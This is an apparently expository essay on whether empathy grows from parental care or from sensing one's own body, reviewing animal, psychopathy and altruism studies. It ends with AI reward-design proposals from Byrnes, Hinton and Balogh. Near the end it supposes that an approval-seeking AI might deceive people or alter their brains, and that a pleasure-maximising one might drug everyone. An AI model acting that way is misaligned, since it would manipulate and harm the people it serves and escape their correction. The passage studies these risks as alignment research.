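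In *Social regulation of allostasis* (2017), Shir Atzil and Lisa Feldman Barrett supported the argument and added that the brain is fundamentally designed for allostasis, the anticipation of bodily needs. Atzil, Barrett and two colleagues went further in *Growing a social brain* (2018), proposing that babies are not born with brain circuits dedicated to social life. In their account, babies learn to value other people because other people keep babies' bodies in balance, and they could learn this with the same general abilities they use to learn anything else.

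If this is right, parental care is a cause of the interoceptive mechanism. The parenting circuit makes an adult respond to a crying infant, and the response teaches the infant what its own states are and how they relate to another person's behavior. Years later, the child uses this knowledge to understand a friend. But the argument can't explain why the adult responds in the first place. Someone has to be motivated to feed the baby before the baby can learn from being fed, so an innate parental motive, or something very like one, has to come first. Virgin female mice can care for pups, which shows that this motive doesn't depend on having given birth.

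### Oxytocin and the weight of bodily signals

A baby will learn faster from a feed if its brain gives more weight to the feeling of becoming full. Quattrocki and Friston (2014), in *Autism, oxytocin and interoception*, propose that oxytocin sets this weight by raising the precision of bodily signals in some situations and lowering it in others. The hiker example showed the effect of such a change, when a shift in the precision of signals from her chest moved the estimate from 88 to 112 beats per minute.

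During a feed, oxytocin would raise the precision, or weight, of signals of warmth and fullness. Suppose a baby expects 0 out of 10 relief from seeing its mother's face, and a feed then brings 10. If the relief has a weight of 0.2, the baby's expectation rises to 2, but with a weight of 0.8 it rises to 8. After enough feeds, the face matters even when the baby isn't hungry. Quattrocki and Friston note that by three or four months, eye contact alone can soothe a baby. Later in life, oxytocin would often lower the precision of bodily signals, so that a person can shift attention from their own body to somebody else.

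Some experiments fit this theory. Mice that can't make oxytocin don't recognize their mother's scent, though they can still use smell to remember where food is. When separated from their mothers, such pups don't call as normal pups do. Other evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2014. Quattrocki and Friston relied partly on the early nasal-spray experiments, which larger trials have mostly failed to support. They also cited mice without the oxytocin receptor, which groomed themselves more and other mice less. But Geng's team found that mice without oxytocin groomed an injured cagemate normally.

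Their main prediction was that autism might result from a failure of the oxytocin system early in life. According to *A Developmental Framework for Embodiment Research*, studies of how well autistic adults sense their own bodies have had mixed results. Oxytocin spray failed in Sikich's trial, but that doesn't refute the idea, because the children may have been past the age when, according to the theory, oxytocin matters most.

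The theory's flexibility is a bigger problem. If oxytocin can either raise or lower the weight of bodily signals, the theory can explain almost any effect of oxytocin on empathy after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict whether the weight will rise or fall in a given situation, and then measure it.

### Synchrony and deprivation

Parents' and babies' bodies influence each other. In 2011, Ruth Feldman and colleagues recorded the heartbeats of mothers and their three-month-old babies during face-to-face play. Their heart rhythms were coordinated to within a second, and more closely when their expressions or voices were also synchronized. But a lively game might speed up both hearts without either one affecting the other.

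Sara Waters, Tessa West and Wendy Berry Mendes ran a better test of cause and effect in 2014. They separated mothers from their one-year-olds and gave some of the mothers a stressful speaking task in front of critical strangers. After they were reunited, the babies' bodily stress matched their mothers', although the babies had not seen the task. In a later experiment by the group, babies on their mother's lap matched her more closely than babies in a chair beside her. So a baby registers its caregiver's state, partly through touch. But the perception-action model would also predict this, and neither experiment shows that babies learn about their own bodies this way.

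Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied what a devoted caregiver contributes by following 136 young children living in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children. They randomly assigned half to foster families and left the rest in ordinary care, which usually meant the institution at first. When the children were about 12, Katie McLaughlin and colleagues gave them stressful tasks such as making a speech. Those who had been left in ordinary care had unusually weak hormonal and nervous-system responses. Those who had gone to foster families responded much more like children who had never lived in an institution, especially if they had moved before about the age of two.

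This is the best evidence that early care shapes how people regulate their own bodies, because children were chosen at random for foster care. It doesn't show which part of family life mattered, since foster children also got more conversation, more play and a steadier home. McLaughlin measured how the children responded to their own stress, which leaves open how they would have responded to other people's.

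Animal studies come closer to measuring care for others. Quattrocki and Friston describe rhesus monkeys that were raised without a caregiver and had less oxytocin in the fluid around the brain. The monkeys with less oxytocin also groomed others less and spent more time alone. In 1999, Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues moved newborn rats between mothers that licked their pups a lot and mothers that licked them little. Daughters born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones were less fearful and licked their own pups a lot. The care a rat receives as a pup can therefore influence the care it later gives. Nobody tested whether those daughters also comforted distressed adults.

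### Two kinds of experience in mice

Two mouse studies from 2026 did measure comforting, but neither altered the maternal care that pups received. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo deprived mice of peers. They housed some mice alone from weaning, at 21 days, either for two weeks or until adulthood, and others alone for two weeks as adults. To create a stressed mouse, they confined it in a narrow tube for half an hour.

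In one test, the researchers put a stressed mouse in the observer's cage and timed the grooming. In the other, they put a stressed mouse and an unstressed one under wire cups and measured how much longer the observer spent with the stressed one.

| When the mouse lived alone | Spent longer with the stressed mouse | Groomed stressed mice more than unstressed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | Yes |
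| From weaning to adulthood | No | No |
| For two weeks from weaning | No | No |
| The same, then at least two months with companions | No | No |
| For two weeks as an adult | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues conclude that adolescence is a sensitive period for learning to recognize distress, and that recognizing distress isn't enough to make a mouse help. The adult isolates are good evidence for the second conclusion. They spent longer with the stressed mouse, so they must have detected some difference, yet they did not groom it more.

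The first conclusion is less secure. The cup test measures preference, so a mouse that noticed another's stress but was afraid to approach would look the same as one that hadn't noticed. The isolated mice sometimes froze in front of the cups. Those that later lived with companions stopped freezing but still showed no preference, so fear is a less likely explanation in their case. The evidence that company failed to restore grooming comes from only eight mice, which tended to groom the stressed mouse more (p = 0.11).

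Sun and colleagues manipulated a much briefer experience. Stressed male mice spent an hour with a partner that either could touch them or was behind a mesh. One or two days later, the males whose partner could touch them groomed a stressed mouse more, whether it was their original partner or a different cagemate. By then they were no less anxious than the other males, so lingering calm doesn't explain the difference.

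Touch seems to have mattered, because a drug that dulls sensation in the skin reduced the effect when the males received it before their partner's attention. Males that had received more grooming later gave more, while the amount of sniffing or huddling they had received made no clear difference. But Sun and colleagues calculated this correlation from pairs in which the same two mice met both times, so some pairs may have groomed each other more in general. The people who scored the videos also knew which group each mouse belonged to.

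This result resembles the developmental argument on a small scale, because an animal that has been comforted becomes more likely to comfort another. But the males did not need to be comforted first, since those kept behind the mesh also groomed stressed partners more than unstressed ones. Sun and colleagues interpret the result as reciprocity, a tendency to help after receiving help, which requires no theory about how a mouse represents its own body. Researchers could test the developmental argument by fostering pups with mothers that lick a lot or a little, as Francis and Meaney did, and then observing how the grown offspring treat a stressed adult.

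### Why another's state would matter

Interoceptive inference is hard to refute because it has many adjustable parts. If the hiker estimates her heart rate at 88, the signals from her chest may have been imprecise, or her prediction may have been unusually confident. Only the ratio of the two precisions affects the estimate, so a researcher who sees only the estimate can always find values that fit. Researchers can avoid this problem by manipulating the precisions separately, for example by making a signal noisier, and checking whether the estimate moves by the amount the formula requires. A mismatch would refute the particular version of the theory being tested, but not the broad theory.

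Even if every prediction were confirmed, knowing another's state would still be different from caring about it. The hiker's estimate that her friend is at 7 on a scale of coldness does not by itself make her give him her coat. Someone who wanted him to suffer could use the same estimate. Lee's adult isolates could tell which mouse was stressed but did not comfort it, and simulated agents can detect another's need without helping.

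Defenders of the theory can answer with Seth and Friston's argument that the brain's models of the body exist mainly to regulate it, and need to be accurate only so far as that helps. An estimate that blood sugar is falling matters to an animal from the start, because an animal that ignores it dies. If a baby's body stays in balance only through its caregiver, then the caregiver's state matters to the baby in the same way. As children grow up, friends and partners take over some of the caregiver's role in regulating their bodies, and a friend's distress then disturbs that regulation.

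This explains attachment well. It also implies that the vulnerability route would require a machine not only to have a body at risk but also to depend on others for its upkeep, at least while it was learning.

But dependence gives an animal a reason to care only about those it depends on, much as a diver cares about an air tank. It doesn't explain why the hiker would help a stranger she will never see again. It explains parental care even less well, since a mother can survive without her baby. And if a friend's distress disturbs the hiker's own regulation, she can correct the disturbance by helping him, by walking away, or by giving the signal less weight.

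The theory can describe a mother who, of these responses, only ever helps. Suppose her brain predicts that her pup is warm, and finding the pup cold never changes that prediction. The error then remains until she has brought the pup back to the nest, so the prediction is in effect a goal. Her own infancy might have taught her what cold feels like, but it isn't obvious how it could have taught her a fixed prediction that another animal is warm. In mice, the MPOA is the best candidate for the source of that prediction.

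## When feeling and caring come apart

People who care unusually little or unusually much about others can help test the two accounts of empathy's origin. If the parental-care account is right, a person could have ordinary feelings about their own body and still care little about other people. If the interoceptive account is right, someone who cares unusually little should also be unusual in how they register pain or danger to themselves.

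### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behavior. People with it get hungry, feel the cold and can be injured like anyone else. Clinicians usually assess it with a checklist of 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and treat a total of 25 or 30 as the threshold. Researchers often split the score into two factors, one for callous and manipulative traits and one for impulsive and antisocial traits.

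In 2013, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and their colleagues compared brain activity in 18 offenders with psychopathy, brought from high-security institutions to a scanner in Groningen, and 26 other people. Everyone watched the same short clips twice, first as they would watch a favorite film and then while trying to feel what one of the actors was feeling. The clips showed one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Finally, the researchers touched each participant's own hand in similar ways, including slapping it, to find the brain regions that responded to the real experience.

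During the first viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Gazzola suggests in Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) that people with psychopathy tend to empathize less but can do it when they need to. This might explain how someone can charm a victim and then feel little about hurting them.

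*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. Another weakness is that everyone saw the clips with instructions second, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the comparison group had lost interest.

A team from the universities of Chicago and New Mexico got a less hopeful result. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. In the 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores, the anterior insula and cingulate cortex responded normally when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, but their brain responses were atypical when they imagined them happening to someone else. The more callous and manipulative a man was, the less his insula and amygdala responded. The instructions may explain why the result differed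 from Meffert's, since imagining an accident happening to someone else doesn't require trying to feel what that person feels.

These men seem able to represent their own pain without responding normally to another person's. This fits the parental-care account better than the interoceptive one, although the men only imagined a crushed finger, which is not the same as having one.

Mayer (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, tested whether prompting empathy also changes behavior. Violent offenders and a comparison group watched videos, some chosen to arouse empathy, and after each video decided how much money to share in a game. The offenders shared less overall, but the empathy-arousing videos substantially increased sharing in both groups. This supports Gazzola's interpretation, at least for small sums given immediately after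 a video.

In a recent review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues question whether people with psychopathy lack empathy at all. They collected 66 studies of 5,711 people, which reported 1,672 results. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, 89% of these results were not statistically significant, and the proportion was higher in studies with more statistical power. Even if psychopathy had no connection with empathy, about 5% of results should have been significant by chance, and the actual 11% is only about twice that.

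But counting nonsignificant results doesn't measure how large a difference is. Many of the tests asked people to name the emotion in a face, which is cognitive empathy, and a callous person might do that well. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, from 2026, separates empathic concern from perspective-taking. Men with more callous and manipulative traits reported less concern, while those with more impulsive and antisocial traits reported less skill at taking another's perspective. The men rated their own empathy, and clinicians also count lack of empathy when they score psychopathy. The evidence for reduced concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people with psychopathy lack empathy altogether.

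### Do people with psychopathy feel less threatened?

Supporters of the vulnerability route can reply that people with psychopathy have vulnerable bodies but don't react to risk as other people do. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* traces this old idea to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described the typical psychopath as "incapable of anxiety". It also notes that psychopathic offenders are especially likely to reoffend, as if the threat of punishment had little effect on them.

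The best evidence for the reply is *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019), which combined 12 studies of 1,112 male offenders. The studies measured automatic reactions to threats, such as sweating before a shock or blinking at a sudden noise. Men with more callous and manipulative traits reacted less (r = −0.22), but impulsive and antisocial traits had almost no relationship with these reactions (r = −0.005, in nine studies). Weak reactions to threat are therefore linked to callousness rather than to criminality in general, as the interoceptive account would predict.

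The relationship is modest, though. Squaring the correlation shows that callous traits account for about 5% of the variation in reactions to threat. A weak bodily reaction also doesn't prove that someone feels no fear. BioSpace's *Psychopaths Feel Fear But See No Danger, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam Study* describes a review by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues, which concluded that people with psychopathy have trouble detecting threats but found little evidence that they consciously feel less fear. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports an experiment that found the opposite of what the low-fear theory predicts.

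Research on pain and other bodily feelings is equally mixed. *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (Visser, 2026) summarizes a review of eight studies of 573 students and other volunteers. Those with bolder and meaner personalities tolerated more pressure and stronger electric shocks, but not colder water, and some may have been showing off to the researcher. *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* (Gao, Murphy and Kofler, 2026) describes a study in which 114 people played an online ball game and the other players, who were simulated, stopped throwing them the ball. The more coldhearted participants reported fewer bodily sensations, such as a pounding heart or a lump in the throat. But people who don't mind being left out may have fewer sensations to report, and studies of offenders have found no such relationship.

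Even if reduced fear is part of psychopathy, it may not cause the lack of concern. The amygdala responds both to threats and to other people's fear, so a single fault there could weaken both responses.

Psychopathy shows that having a body at risk isn't enough to make someone care about others. It doesn't show that caring is possible without such a body, because everyone with psychopathy has one. The parental account can explain psychopathy more easily, as a capacity for care that signs of need don't reliably activate. Similarly, virgin male mice have a capacity for care that signals from the nose suppress. But this is only an analogy until someone shows that psychopathy affects the human version of the parenting circuit.

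### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year donate a kidney to someone they don't know. Abigail Marsh and her colleagues at Georgetown University scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ, and published the results in *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014).

The participants looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, the donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more strongly to fearful faces, and the donors were relatively better at recognizing fear. Earlier studies had found the reverse in people with psychopathy, so Marsh and her colleagues proposed that the two groups lie toward opposite ends of a "caring continuum". WGBH's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014) adds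 that most of the tests found no difference between donors and other people. The groups were small, so a few positive results among many tests need confirmation.

Marsh has also argued that a fearful face, with its wide eyes and raised brows, resembles a baby's. If so, the donors' sensitivity to fear would fit the parental account, because they would be responding strongly to something like an infant's signal of need.

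A follow-up, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019), gives some support to the interoceptive account. The researchers scanned 29 donors and 28 other people as they watched a device press painfully on the thumbnail of a stranger they had briefly met. Participants watched again after being asked to imagine how she felt, and then had it done to themselves. The researchers trained a computer program to recognize a participant's own pain from brain activity and tested whether it could also recognize when that participant was watching the stranger's pain. They also trained it on watching the stranger's pain and tested it on the participant's own, and repeated both analyses for the anxious wait before each painful press.

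| What the participants watched | Without instructions | After instructions to empathize |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's pain | Donors' own and observed pain were more alike in the right anterior insula, cingulate and a movement-planning area | No significant difference between the groups |
| The stranger waiting for pain | Donors' own and observed fear were more alike in the left anterior insula | Donors' own and observed fear were more alike in the cingulate and visual cortex |

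As in Meffert's experiment, asking people to empathize with pain reduced the difference between groups. The result for fear suggests that donors may also be better at sharing another's fear, even when everyone is trying to share it. But the program only had to distinguish painful or frightening moments from harmless ones, so it may have detected something general, such as unpleasantness or importance. Donors also rated the stranger's pain about the same as other people did (4.1 versus 3.9).

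Donors were less sensitive to their own pain. O'Connell and colleagues had to set the pressure at an average of 40 units for donors and 26 for the others to make it equally painful for both groups. This is some evidence against the idea that people feel more for others because they feel more themselves. Visser's summary also links mean and bold personalities with a high tolerance for pressure, so both very generous and rather callous people may have it. Donors may tolerate more pain because people who dread it are less likely to volunteer for surgery.

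Researchers studied the donors after they had given a kidney, so the experience could have changed them. Still, their altruism seems to be about suffering in particular. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 other people and found that the donors were more concerned about harm but no more concerned about any other moral principle it measured.

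### When people can walk away

Few people would give a stranger a kidney merely to stop feeling upset, since they could just think about something else. In the early 1980s, Batson used the same reasoning to study why people help in less dramatic situations. He and his colleagues had women watch someone called Elaine receive electric shocks, apparently live on a screen. Elaine found the shocks especially unpleasant, and the researchers asked each woman whether she would take the remaining ones herself.

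*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains the design. The researchers told some women that Elaine shared their values and interests, which should make them feel concern for her, and told others that she was very different. They also told some that they could leave if they didn't want to help, and others that they would have to stay and watch. A woman who only wants to stop feeling upset should leave if she can. One who wants Elaine to stop suffering should help either way, because Elaine will go on getting shocks after she leaves. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* reports how many offered to help:

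| | Could leave | Had to stay and watch |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar | 91% | 82% |

Among the women who could get away, 91% of those who thought Elaine was similar to them helped her, compared with 18% of those who thought she was different. Most of the women who thought she was different did help when they could not get away. Each group had only 11 women, but the difference between 18% and 91% is too large to be explained by a couple of unusually kind participants.

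Psychologists have proposed other explanations. One is that leaving the room doesn't erase the memory of Elaine, and someone who identifies with her may expect to feel worse about abandoning her. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues led some volunteers to believe that they would soon forget about a person in need. Those who felt concern still tended to help, which counts against this explanation.

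In 1987, Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that feeling for a victim makes people sad, and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. When people believed a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't improve it, concern no longer led to more help. Batson's team replied with experiments in which people expected something else to improve their mood, and those who felt concern helped anyway. The pill might also have distracted people from the victim, so Cialdini's result doesn't settle the question.

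Cialdini later suggested that people help those they feel at one with, and so are partly helping themselves. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* discusses the related possibility that the women helped Elaine because they saw her as one of their own group. These explanations bear on the interoceptive account because a sense of oneness could make Elaine's harm feel like the observer's own.

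However, feeling too much at one with someone who is suffering seems to discourage people from helping. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* describes research in which people who merge themselves with a sufferer become absorbed in their own distress and withdraw. Small children who see someone upset may climb into a parent's lap to be comforted themselves. In several studies, children who could recognize themselves in a mirror were more likely to help later, perhaps because they could tell that the distress wasn't theirs.

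More recent work generally supports the distinction between concern and personal distress. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* reports that people who feel more sympathy tend to help more, while those who feel more personal distress help no more, or even less, when they can avoid the victim. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, researchers scanned people who could give up money to reduce a stranger's pain and concluded that empathic concern drives this kind of sacrifice.

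This is a problem for any version of the interoceptive account in which feeling another's distress is enough to make someone help. Batson's experiments suggest that people also have a motive to relieve the other person's distress, but not that this motive evolved from caring for babies.

### Training empathy and training compassion

If feeling with someone and caring about them are different, it should be possible to strengthen one more than the other. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues tried this in an experiment published in 2014. They gave 25 women a day of empathy training, in which the women practiced sharing other people's suffering. Later, the same women had a day of compassion training, in which they practiced extending to strangers the warmth they felt for people close to them. They also practiced at home. Another 28 women had two days of memory training.

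*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* summarizes the results. After the empathy training, the women felt worse when they watched videos of other people and had more activity in the anterior insula and cingulate. After the compassion training, they had more positive feelings, the rise in negative feelings shrank, and activity increased in other regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum.

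The effects of the two trainings fit the two accounts fairly well. Empathy training strengthened the responses that the interoceptive account emphasizes, and on their own those responses were mainly unpleasant. Compassion training strengthened activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to infants. But the women had spent hours practicing pleasant feelings, which could have activated this region without any connection to parenting.

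The experiment has other limits. The researchers didn't randomly assign women to groups, and the women always had empathy training first, so their feelings might have improved partly because they had grown used to upsetting videos, though the memory group helps to control for this. The amount they practiced at home made no measurable difference. The trial measured feelings and brain activity, not whether the women helped anyone. In an earlier experiment, Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer found that a day of compassion training made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game.

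*Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a later trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of app-based training. Compassion for others improved slightly (d = 0.24–0.35) with both mindfulness exercises and exercises designed to build social and emotional skills, but people didn't get better at inferring what others were thinking. It therefore seems possible to increase compassion without improving this ability, though the increase may not depend on a particular exercise.

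### Enjoying another's pain

Recognizing another's pain can also lead to pleasure. In 2006, Singer and her colleagues had 16 men and 16 women play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't. The volunteers then lay in a scanner and watched both actors receive painful shocks.

*Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* reports that the men's brains in the study by Singer's team responded much less to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's, and a region involved in reward became active. Women still responded to the unfair player's pain, even though they disliked that player too. The men who most wanted revenge had the strongest response in the reward region. Singer's team warned that the difference between the sexes might depend on the punishment being physical, and 16 people of each sex are too few to support general claims about men and women.

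Later experiments varied the design. In 2010, Grit Hein, Singer, Batson and others scanned male football fans as they watched fans of their own team and of a rival team receive shocks. Men whose anterior insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain were more willing to take some of his shocks themselves. Men whose nucleus accumbens responded more to a rival's pain were less willing to help him. The nucleus accumbens is also active when a mother mouse tends her pups, so its activity can accompany either care or unwillingness to help.

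Not every experiment finds a sign of pleasure. In one condition of *Establishing a counter-empathy processing model*, which involved fair and unfair partners, no brain region was significantly more active when volunteers felt the opposite of their partner's emotion than when they shared it. *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* attributes these opposite feelings to competing interests and places them late in the response to another's gain or loss. People may therefore register the gain or loss first and react against it afterwards.

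Neither the parental care account nor the interoception account predicts this well. Empathy that began as parental care should respond to need whether or not the person has played fair, and people who use their own pain to understand another person's shouldn't enjoy seeing that person hurt. Reciprocity explains this better, because people who enjoy punishing cheats are less likely to be cheated. So people's concern for others, whatever its origin, depends partly on what they think of them.

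| Case | What is intact | What is missing or reduced | Which account it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Bodily needs; some ability to empathize when asked | Spontaneous concern; some reactions to threat | Parental care, weakly |
| Kidney donors | Strong responses to strangers' fear and pain | Some sensitivity to their own pain | Interoceptive, weakly |
| People who leave Elaine | Probably their own distress | A motive to help when they can leave | Parental care, moderately |
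| Women after empathy training only | Shared distress | The warmth that compassion training added | Parental care, weakly |
| Men watching an unfair player | Knowledge that the player is in pain | Shared distress and probably concern | Neither |

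## Copying the circuits

Batson's experiments suggest that people have a motive to relieve another's distress, as well as a wish to escape their own. If so, an engineer might try to build that motive directly into an AI. Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out which innate reactions produce it in people. Hinton has said much less about how to create it.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

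Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains reactions that the genes specify in advance. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and these signals train the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem's closest equivalent in AI is a reward function, the part of a program that scores what happens so that the system learns to get higher scores. Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns much as the brain does. Its programmers would have to choose its reward function.

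In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, published online in 2024, Byrnes tries to solve a problem this division creates. If the cortex learns all its concepts from experience, genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the thought "my friend has broken his ankle". That thought reaches the hypothalamus as an unlabeled pattern of activity, yet it has to set off the right innate reaction. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Food is an easier case because genes can connect the taste cells that detect sugar to the brainstem, whereas no sense organ detects another person's sadness.

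### From a friend's pain to a reward

Byrnes's solution has four parts. For the hiker whose friend breaks an ankle, they would work like this:

1. Her brainstem has crude detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. When one of them responds, it turns on a signal that she is thinking about another person.
2. Small learning circuits, many of them in or near the amygdala, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from whatever the cortex is representing. They can turn on the same signal when she only remembers her friend or reads a message from him.
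3. His scream pulls her attention away from the map. Because these circuits learn mainly from what she is attending to, they come to associate alarm with her friend and not with maps.
4. The other-person signal briefly makes her stop attending to her own body. The parts of her cortex that represent how she feels then settle into whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about him. A circuit that learned to recognize displeasure from her own experience now responds to his.

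The steering subsystem can combine these signals. If she is thinking about another person and the circuit indicates displeasure, the displeasure is probably his.

Byrnes then adds two adjustments, one for whether she regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and one for how much seems to be at stake. A rough way to write the result is:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is her level of arousal. Suppose her friend is in pain, so p is −8, and a and f are both 1. Thinking about his pain has a value of −8 for her, and a plan that relieves it looks attractive. If he were a rival, with f at −0.5, thinking about the same pain would have a value of +4 and she would enjoy it. So in this model, compassion and spite come from one circuit. This could explain why some men in Singer's experiment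 seemed to enjoy it when an unfair player was shocked.

Byrnes thinks arousal does more than multiply the other terms. Very high arousal may feel bad in itself, which would fit the finding that the most stressed rats helped least.

The circuit also lets the hiker avoid the −8 by thinking about something else instead of helping her friend, a weakness that Batson's experiment with Elaine was designed to detect. Helping has the added reward of his relief, but if the downsides outweigh that reward, she does better by walking away and forgetting him. Byrnes accepts that people do this, and that a motive to avoid others' suffering can lead them to stop seeing the sufferers as people. An engineer would want a machine that helps even when it could ignore the problem, and copying this circuit wouldn't guarantee that.

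### How the link could survive learning

The fourth step would fail if the circuit kept learning while the hiker looked at her friend. It would predict that she was about to feel pain, her body would feel none, and the circuit would weaken that prediction. If each error removed a tenth of the prediction, only 12% would be left after 20 errors (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). She would eventually stop responding to his pain.

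Byrnes therefore proposes that this circuit learns only when the observer is attending to her own body, and stops learning when it picks up somebody else's feelings. The rats that watched a cagemate get shocks over six sessions almost stopped freezing. This may show what happens without that protection, or the rats may just have got used to the sight.

This proposal depends on the interoceptive account, because the circuit can recognize another's displeasure only by learning from the animal's own. A machine with the same design would need states of its own that are good or bad for it, though the bad ones wouldn't have to threaten its survival. Engineers might avoid this requirement by finding the concepts of human emotions that a trained system has already learned and labeling them directly. Byrnes currently leans toward this approach but hasn't settled how to keep the labels accurate as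 the system learns more.

### How much evidence there is

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and feels fairly good about the role of attention. He describes the particular social instincts as more speculative and "oversimplified at best". A May 2026 preprint version with the same title uses the same elements.

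Each ingredient has some support from neuroscience, but nobody has shown that they work together to produce compassion. Byrnes doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy signal is. He guesses that the other-person signal comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because those groups are often involved in social behavior. This looks like a better guess now that the UCLA team has found neurons there that mice use to comfort other adults, although cells that drive grooming may not detect another animal's presence. He suggests finding the brain's innate face detector and tracing where its signals go. Another test would be whether the brain's response to its own heartbeat dips for a fraction of a second when a face appears.

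Byrnes also points out that a rat could help another simply because happy squeaks are innately rewarding, without the simulation of the other rat's feelings that his theory describes. If so, the best experiments on helping, which used rodents, may provide little evidence about the mechanism he wants to copy.

Parental care plays almost no part in Byrnes's theory. He lists parenting alongside mating, fighting and huddling as innate behaviors toward members of one's own species, but doesn't claim that compassion evolved from parenting. His theory is compatible with Preston's but doesn't depend on it. If comforting turned out to have evolved from mating instead, an engineer following Byrnes would have no reason to change the design.

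### What the same rewards might do in a machine

In two follow-up posts in November 2025, Byrnes named the circuit's main products "Sympathy Reward", the pleasure you get when someone else feels good, and "Approval Reward", the pleasure you get when someone feels good about you. He thinks the same circuit produces both because it responds strongly to eye contact, and someone looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you.

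Neither reward would be safe on its own in a powerful AI. An AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them. One that only wanted approval might deceive people, or alter their brains to make them admire it more. Byrnes thinks people avoid the first outcome partly because Approval Reward leads them to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. He hopes some combination of the two rewards would have a similar effect on an AI, but he doesn't know the right balance. In December 2025 he called for a new field of research on designing reward functions.

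He also warns against assuming that a machine with human drives would behave like a human. It would not grow up in a human body or family. Its detectors for people might respond to teddy bears, or fail to respond to people it knew only as entries in a database. People also usually deal with others about as powerful as themselves, who can catch them lying and object. Drives that make people behave decently under those conditions might not do so in a machine that nobody could challenge.

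### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton called for AI to have "maternal instincts" at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He has repeated the idea since, including in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna in October 2026, as Balogh (2026) recounts in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered, "Not really," and added that we have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself."

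The example shows that greater intelligence doesn't prevent care. But a baby influences its mother because her brain already responds to its cries, and the same cries may not affect another animal this way. A virgin male mouse is also far more capable than a pup, yet he often kills it. The comparison therefore gives engineers a goal, but they still need a way to reach it, which is the problem Byrnes is trying to solve.

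Hinton also thinks that a caring AI would not want to switch off its own care, even if it could. A human mother might well refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, because she would foresee what would happen to the child. But this argument assumes that the machine already cares when it makes the choice, so it does not rule out care that was faulty from the start or that weakens gradually without any decision to give it up.

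### An attempt to build it

Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Budapest, published the paper on Hinton's proposal in November 2026. He argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulation, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to take other people's needs into account and is then removed.

In the tiny simulated world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water, and the child must serve each request within two steps. The child can give water, work on a task of its own for a reward, or replace the water, which is sometimes poisoned. Failing to serve someone in time counts as harm, and poisoning someone counts as worse harm.

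Balogh first shows why punishing harm isn't enough. Suppose the child gets 3 points for serving someone, r points for doing its own task instead, and a penalty of c points for the harm this causes. It will prefer its own task whenever r − c > 3, so a penalty of 1,000 stops working once the task is worth more than 1,003. To avoid this, the child learns a separate score for how acceptable each action is, and a veto removes the unacceptable actions before the child chooses the one it likes best. When every action would do some harm, only the least harmful remain.

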